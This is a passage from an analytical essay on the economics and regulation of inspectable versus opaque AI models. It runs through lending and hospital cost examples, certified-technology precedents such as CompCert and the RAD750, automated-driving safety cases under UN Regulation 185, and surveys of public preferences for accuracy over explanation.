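The lender has the same error rates and loan values as the earlier hypothetical lender with 100,000 applicants, so it loses $8,000 on each extra bad loan it approves and $1,000 in profit on each extra good loan it turns away. American law would let this lender use an opaque model, so legal access is worth only the $60,000 a year it would otherwise spend validating an explanation method. In two years out of five, someone reading the model finds a mistake that would have cost $100,000.

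The inspectable model wins, but only just. If the opaque model's advantage grows from 10 bad loans avoided to 12, the lender should switch.

The lender should also switch to the opaque model if it grows beyond 24,000 applications a year. The penalty costs $4.50 per application and inspection returns $2, a net loss of $2.50, while the saving on validation stays at $60,000 regardless of volume. A reasons requirement may therefore keep small lenders using scorecards while large ones, which have the most money for research, switch to opaque models.

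An inspection requirement changes the result. If the hypothetical lender could legally use only a readable model, that model would be worth the lender's whole profit from lending, about $13.5 million at the margins given earlier. An opaque model would have to avoid about 1,500 bad loans a year to outweigh that. Only about 1,000 of the 20,000 applicants would default, so even an opaque model that avoided every default would fall short.

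The hospital network uses its model to decide which patients a nurse should phone after they go home. With the inspectable model, 40 more patients a year who could have stayed well return to hospital. The supplier charges $150,000 less because its software avoids FDA review under the exemption for reviewable advice. Once every five years, someone reading the model finds a fault, like the one with asthma, that would have caused 240 readmissions at a total cost of $3.6 million.

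The network should switch to the opaque model once its advantage exceeds 58 readmissions. But this result depends heavily on how often inspection works, which is the number researchers know least about. If readers found such a fault only once in ten years, the benefit would fall to $510,000, and the opaque model would already be the better choice.

A frontier model could also make up the inspectable model's $270,000 advantage, or $5.40 per patient, by doing other work. If it also wrote discharge letters, it would need to save only a few minutes of staff time per patient. However, the network can buy a frontier model for the letters and keep the inspectable one for deciding whom to phone. The frontier model's wider range of uses threatens the inspectable product only if a supplier sells the two functions together or a second system costs too much to maintain.

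The condition also leaves out losses to people other than the buyer. A creditworthy person who can't get a loan may lose far more than the lender's $1,000 profit. Applicants therefore have more reason than the lender to want the opaque model if it makes fewer such mistakes, or the inspectable one if reading it could reveal a fault that affects hundreds of them.

### How older certified technology survived

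Several technologies have survived for decades because a few demanding customers needed them. One is the verified compiler. A compiler translates a program into processor instructions, and a faulty one can add errors. CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed at the French research institute Inria, comes with a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves the program's meaning.

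In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported testing a range of C compilers with random programs. They found more than 325 previously unreported bugs, but the only errors they found in CompCert were in the parts its proof didn't cover.

The capability penalty was small. In Leroy's 2009 measurements, programs compiled with CompCert ran about 12% slower than those compiled with GCC, a standard free compiler, at a common optimisation setting. In aviation the penalty could disappear. Airbus engineers who evaluated CompCert for flight control software said they normally turned optimisation off so that they could match each piece of machine code to the source. With a proof that the translation was correct, they could consider turning it back on. AbsInt, a small German company, sells CompCert commercially, and one customer has used it in control software for emergency generators at nuclear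 power plants.

The verified operating system kernel seL4 shows that a product can outlast its research funding. It took about 20 person-years to build and prove correct, including the work on tools. In 2021 CSIRO, the Australian government's research agency, stopped funding the group that had created it. The software stayed in use with the support of a foundation, and the researchers continued at the University of New South Wales, but they had to find other funding. Organisations that depended on seL4 had not been paying enough to secure the group's future.

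Spacecraft show how far behind a protected technology can fall. Perseverance, a NASA rover that landed on Mars in 2021, uses the RAD750, a radiation-hardened version of the 1997 processor from Apple's first iMacs. The RAD750 runs at up to 200 megahertz, while the small helicopter that travelled with the rover used a phone processor with more than ten times that clock speed. NASA accepted the greater risk for the helicopter, which was an experiment. The helicopter flew 72 times instead of the planned five.

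The RAD750 had a tiny market, with only a little over 150 in spacecraft by 2010. At the roughly $200,000 per board reported in the early 2000s, that comes to about $30 million in sales over nearly a decade. This was enough to keep an existing design in production, but not to develop a modern one from scratch. NASA paid for much of the improvement, giving the chipmaker Microchip a $50 million contract in 2022 to develop a successor with at least 100 times the computing capacity.

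Aviation has a similar lag. Multicore processors became common in personal computers after 2005, but European regulators did not publish formal guidance on certifying them for aircraft until 2022, and American regulators followed in 2024. One difficulty is that cores that share memory can delay each other in ways that are hard to predict.

Scorecards have a much larger market. FICO earned about $920 million from its scores in its 2024 financial year. It keeps the points secret, so customers can't read the model, but it has kept improving and selling this type of design for decades, though no law requires it. On tabular data, scorecards also lag opaque models by much less than a Mars rover's computer lags a phone.

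These precedents make it plausible that inspectable products will survive, though some of them had little to do with readability. NASA bought the RAD750 because it tolerates radiation and had a record of working in space. Airlines keep old computers partly because new ones would need new certification evidence. Certification favors products that already have approval, so it can protect an opaque model too. Once a neural network has passed a clinical study and hospitals have installed it, a company with a readable competitor has to pay for its own study and persuade the hospitals to switch.

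Research costs may matter less in future. Frontier models can already write proofs and draft inspectable systems, so a small group might now do work that once took 20 person-years. Inspectable designs would then depend on progress in opaque models, much as the RAD750 depended on a processor that IBM and Motorola had developed for a larger market.

### Automated driving and the safety case

Automated driving is the most worrying precedent for inspectable designs, because regulators faced a new safety-critical technology and allowed systems that nobody can read. Traditionally, neural networks recognised the road and other traffic, then partly hand-written software predicted what would happen and planned a path. An end-to-end system uses a single learned model for the whole task. In early 2024, Tesla replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with one neural network.

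The United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different agreements. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the parties to a 1958 agreement voted unanimously for their version, which lets a vehicle made in one of those countries be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the other agreement.

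The version for the 1958 agreement is Regulation 185. The United Nations (2026) sent it to governments on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The secretary of the working party that drafted it expects it to take effect in January 2027.

The rules require a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the road. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes how manufacturers build it from claims, arguments and evidence, with a competent and careful human driver as the standard. One claim might be that the car brakes at least as well as such a driver when a child runs out from behind a bus. The manufacturer would argue that its tests cover the relevant speeds, distances and weather, then present results from simulations, test tracks and public roads as evidence.

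Manufacturers also need a safety management system, meaning internal procedures for finding and controlling hazards. They must report serious incidents and fit each vehicle with a data recorder. Japan's representative told a UN session in March 2026 that the rules rely more on these measures and the safety case than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft doesn't prescribe a particular technology. An end-to-end system can meet these requirements for evidence.

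Road tests alone can't supply enough evidence that automated cars are safe. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the same calculation as for aircraft, a manufacturer would need about 250 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars have a lower death rate, and it would have to start again after a major change to the software. Regulators therefore also want a safety case and continued monitoring, but they accept opaque models. Nobody has a readable model that can drive from camera images, so an inspection requirement would have kept automated cars off the road. Keeping human drivers isn't a safe alternative, because about 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year.

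### Could explanations become a condition later?

Regulators are still considering the question. In October 2026, Japan proposed a three-step review of end-to-end driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan recognised that these systems respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they depend less on detailed maps. It was concerned that their decisions are hard to inspect, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident.

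Engineers can locate a fault more easily in a driving system with separate stages. If its records show that it misclassified a cyclist as a signpost, they know to work on recognition. If it recognized the cyclist but wrongly predicted that they would stop, the fault is in prediction. With a single network, engineers can replay the scene with changes and see what the car would have done, but they may not find where the mistake arose. Retraining the network on similar scenes could also change how it behaves in other situations.

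Japan then gathered comments from governments and industry. Its status update, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, reports a common view that Regulation 185 generally works for end-to-end systems and that these systems shouldn't get special treatment. But participants considered explainability important. Japan wants to explore it further as a basis for finding and correcting faults, which could lead to amendments or new guidance. Even then, a duty to explain accidents would probably be a reasons requirement aimed at investigators. A good recorder and a reliable way to rerun the network might satisfy it.

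The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, makes a stricter recommendation in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025). It wants developers to design vehicle AI that explains how particular inputs led to particular decisions, partly to stop known risks from returning. The report draws on a January 2023 meeting, held before regulators settled on the present rules. If regulators adopted this advice, structured designs would gain legal access that end-to-end systems might struggle to get.

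Other proposals would instead make it easier to use opaque models. The Netherlands has suggested regulating AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's organisational processes, so manufacturers would not need AI tests for particular products or new approval when a model changes. The American road safety regulator is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases.

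Simple measures can still help people monitor an opaque driving system. The European Commission tested possible warning signs on recorded driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883. This measure is easy to understand, but it only shows that a car is driving dangerously, not why.

Permission to sell a vehicle isn't always enough to remove the driver. On 3 September 2026, Uber began offering rides in London in cars controlled by Wayve, a British company that says it uses end-to-end AI (Wayve, 2026). Transport for London approved up to 15 cars for a one-year supervised trial, according to *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026). Each car has a licensed driver behind the wheel. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* explains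 that the cars have private hire licences, which require a human driver, although Britain had opened a separate route for driverless taxis in May (Popa, 2026). A car with a readable system would also need a driver under that type of licence.

### How structured driving systems have fared

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance chips and software, has promoted a more structured design. It uses neural networks to recognise the surroundings and explicit rules to limit what the car may do. In 2017, its researchers published a formula for the minimum safe distance between two cars in the same lane:

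$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

$v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's reaction time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at $a$ until it reacts and then brakes at only $b_r$, while the front car brakes as hard as $b_f$. For two cars travelling at 30 metres per second, with $\rho = 0.5$ seconds and $a = 2$, $b_r = 4$ and $b_f = 8$ metres per second squared, the safe distance is 79 metres. If the rear car can count on braking at 6 instead of 4, the safe distance falls to 39 metres.

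A regulator can read this rule and argue about the numbers in it. Cautious numbers reduce capability because they make the car leave a large gap, which other drivers will often move into. The rule also needs a correct measurement of the distance, which comes from neural networks. Mobileye's system is therefore easier to analyse than an end-to-end network but isn't an inspectable model.

Mobileye's finances are mixed, but its revenue and share price reveal little about whether buyers want structured designs, because most of its sales are for driver assistance rather than driverless cars. Gasgoo's *Mobileye Q3 FY2026 Revenue Edges Down 2% YoY to $492 Million* (2026) reports that its operating loss narrowed by 25% in that quarter and its adjusted operating profit rose by 20%. The share price reached a new low in late October, according to Globes' *Mobileye slumps to new low* (2026), and fell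 again a few days later even though the results beat forecasts. Globes' *Mobileye falls despite beating analysts on Q3* (2026) suggests investors were worried because the company hadn't named a successor to its chief executive.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is a more encouraging example. It developed its cars with separate stages for recognising, predicting and planning, and was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in spring 2025. The system also relies on large neural networks throughout, and nobody can read its complete decision rule. This suggests that some structure can survive in a competitive market without a legal requirement if it helps engineers build a safer car.

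### Accuracy or an explanation: what the public prefers

Lawmakers are more likely to protect inspectable models if voters want them. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies of attitudes to explainable AI, with 2,475 participants who had no expertise in AI. They defined an AI as explainable if people can explain its decisions in non-technical terms, which is closer to requiring reasons for a decision than to requiring that the model be open to inspection.

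People valued explanations when they didn't have to give anything up to get them. In the first study, 170 Americans rated from 1 to 5 how important an explanation was for each of 20 uses of AI, even if the AI was accurate. The median rating was 5 for parole decisions, 3 for political news and 2 for organising photos. Later studies found higher ratings when a decision mattered more or involved something scarce, such as vaccines.

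The researchers then asked participants to move a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, both a group of 112 people and a representative American sample of 1,344 leaned towards accuracy. They leaned further towards it when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, the same conditions that had made explanations seem more important, but these effects were extremely small in the larger sample.

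The overall preference was also modest. Based on the published test statistics, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many answers must have favoured explanations. The slider also made explanations seem to require a larger loss of accuracy than usual. An AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well anyone can explain it, and few lenders face a choice like that. We can't tell from the study whether people would give up 0.01 of AUC for a model they could understand.

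Two British citizens' juries considered more realistic choices. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, describe how 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry each spent five days in February 2019 hearing experts and discussing four uses of AI. They could choose a rule-based expert system with a full explanation but less accuracy than a human expert, a random forest with a partial explanation and expert-level accuracy, or a deep-learning system that was better than experts but gave no explanation. These were the votes:

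| Use | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In medicine, the jurors largely agreed with London that accuracy matters more than explanation. One said of a kidney transplant, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". For jobs and criminal justice, they gave more weight to helping people learn from a decision and to finding bias in the system. Of the 36 jurors, 26 thought an explanation was at least fairly important in criminal justice, compared with 10 in the stroke case.

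Thirty-six people are a small sample, and the juries disagreed about recruitment. Manchester's votes split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the system with a partial explanation. The researchers set the accuracy levels to offer clear choices, not to match real systems. If the jurors had been told that the readable system was nearly as accurate, more of them might have chosen it for medicine too.

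A newer survey of about 4,000 British adults, published in 2023 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found much less enthusiasm for accuracy alone. Only about one in ten thought that making the most accurate decision was more important than explaining it. The survey asked about decisions in general, whereas the jurors had just heard what a wrong diagnosis could do to a stroke patient. People may support explanations in general but change their minds when they imagine being the patient.

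The jurors were most willing to give up accuracy in areas where the data are often tabular and an inspectable model might be only slightly less accurate. A law that protected such models in hiring or criminal justice could therefore be fairly popular and sacrifice little accuracy. But for job applicants, most jurors accepted a partial explanation from the random forest, an opaque model.
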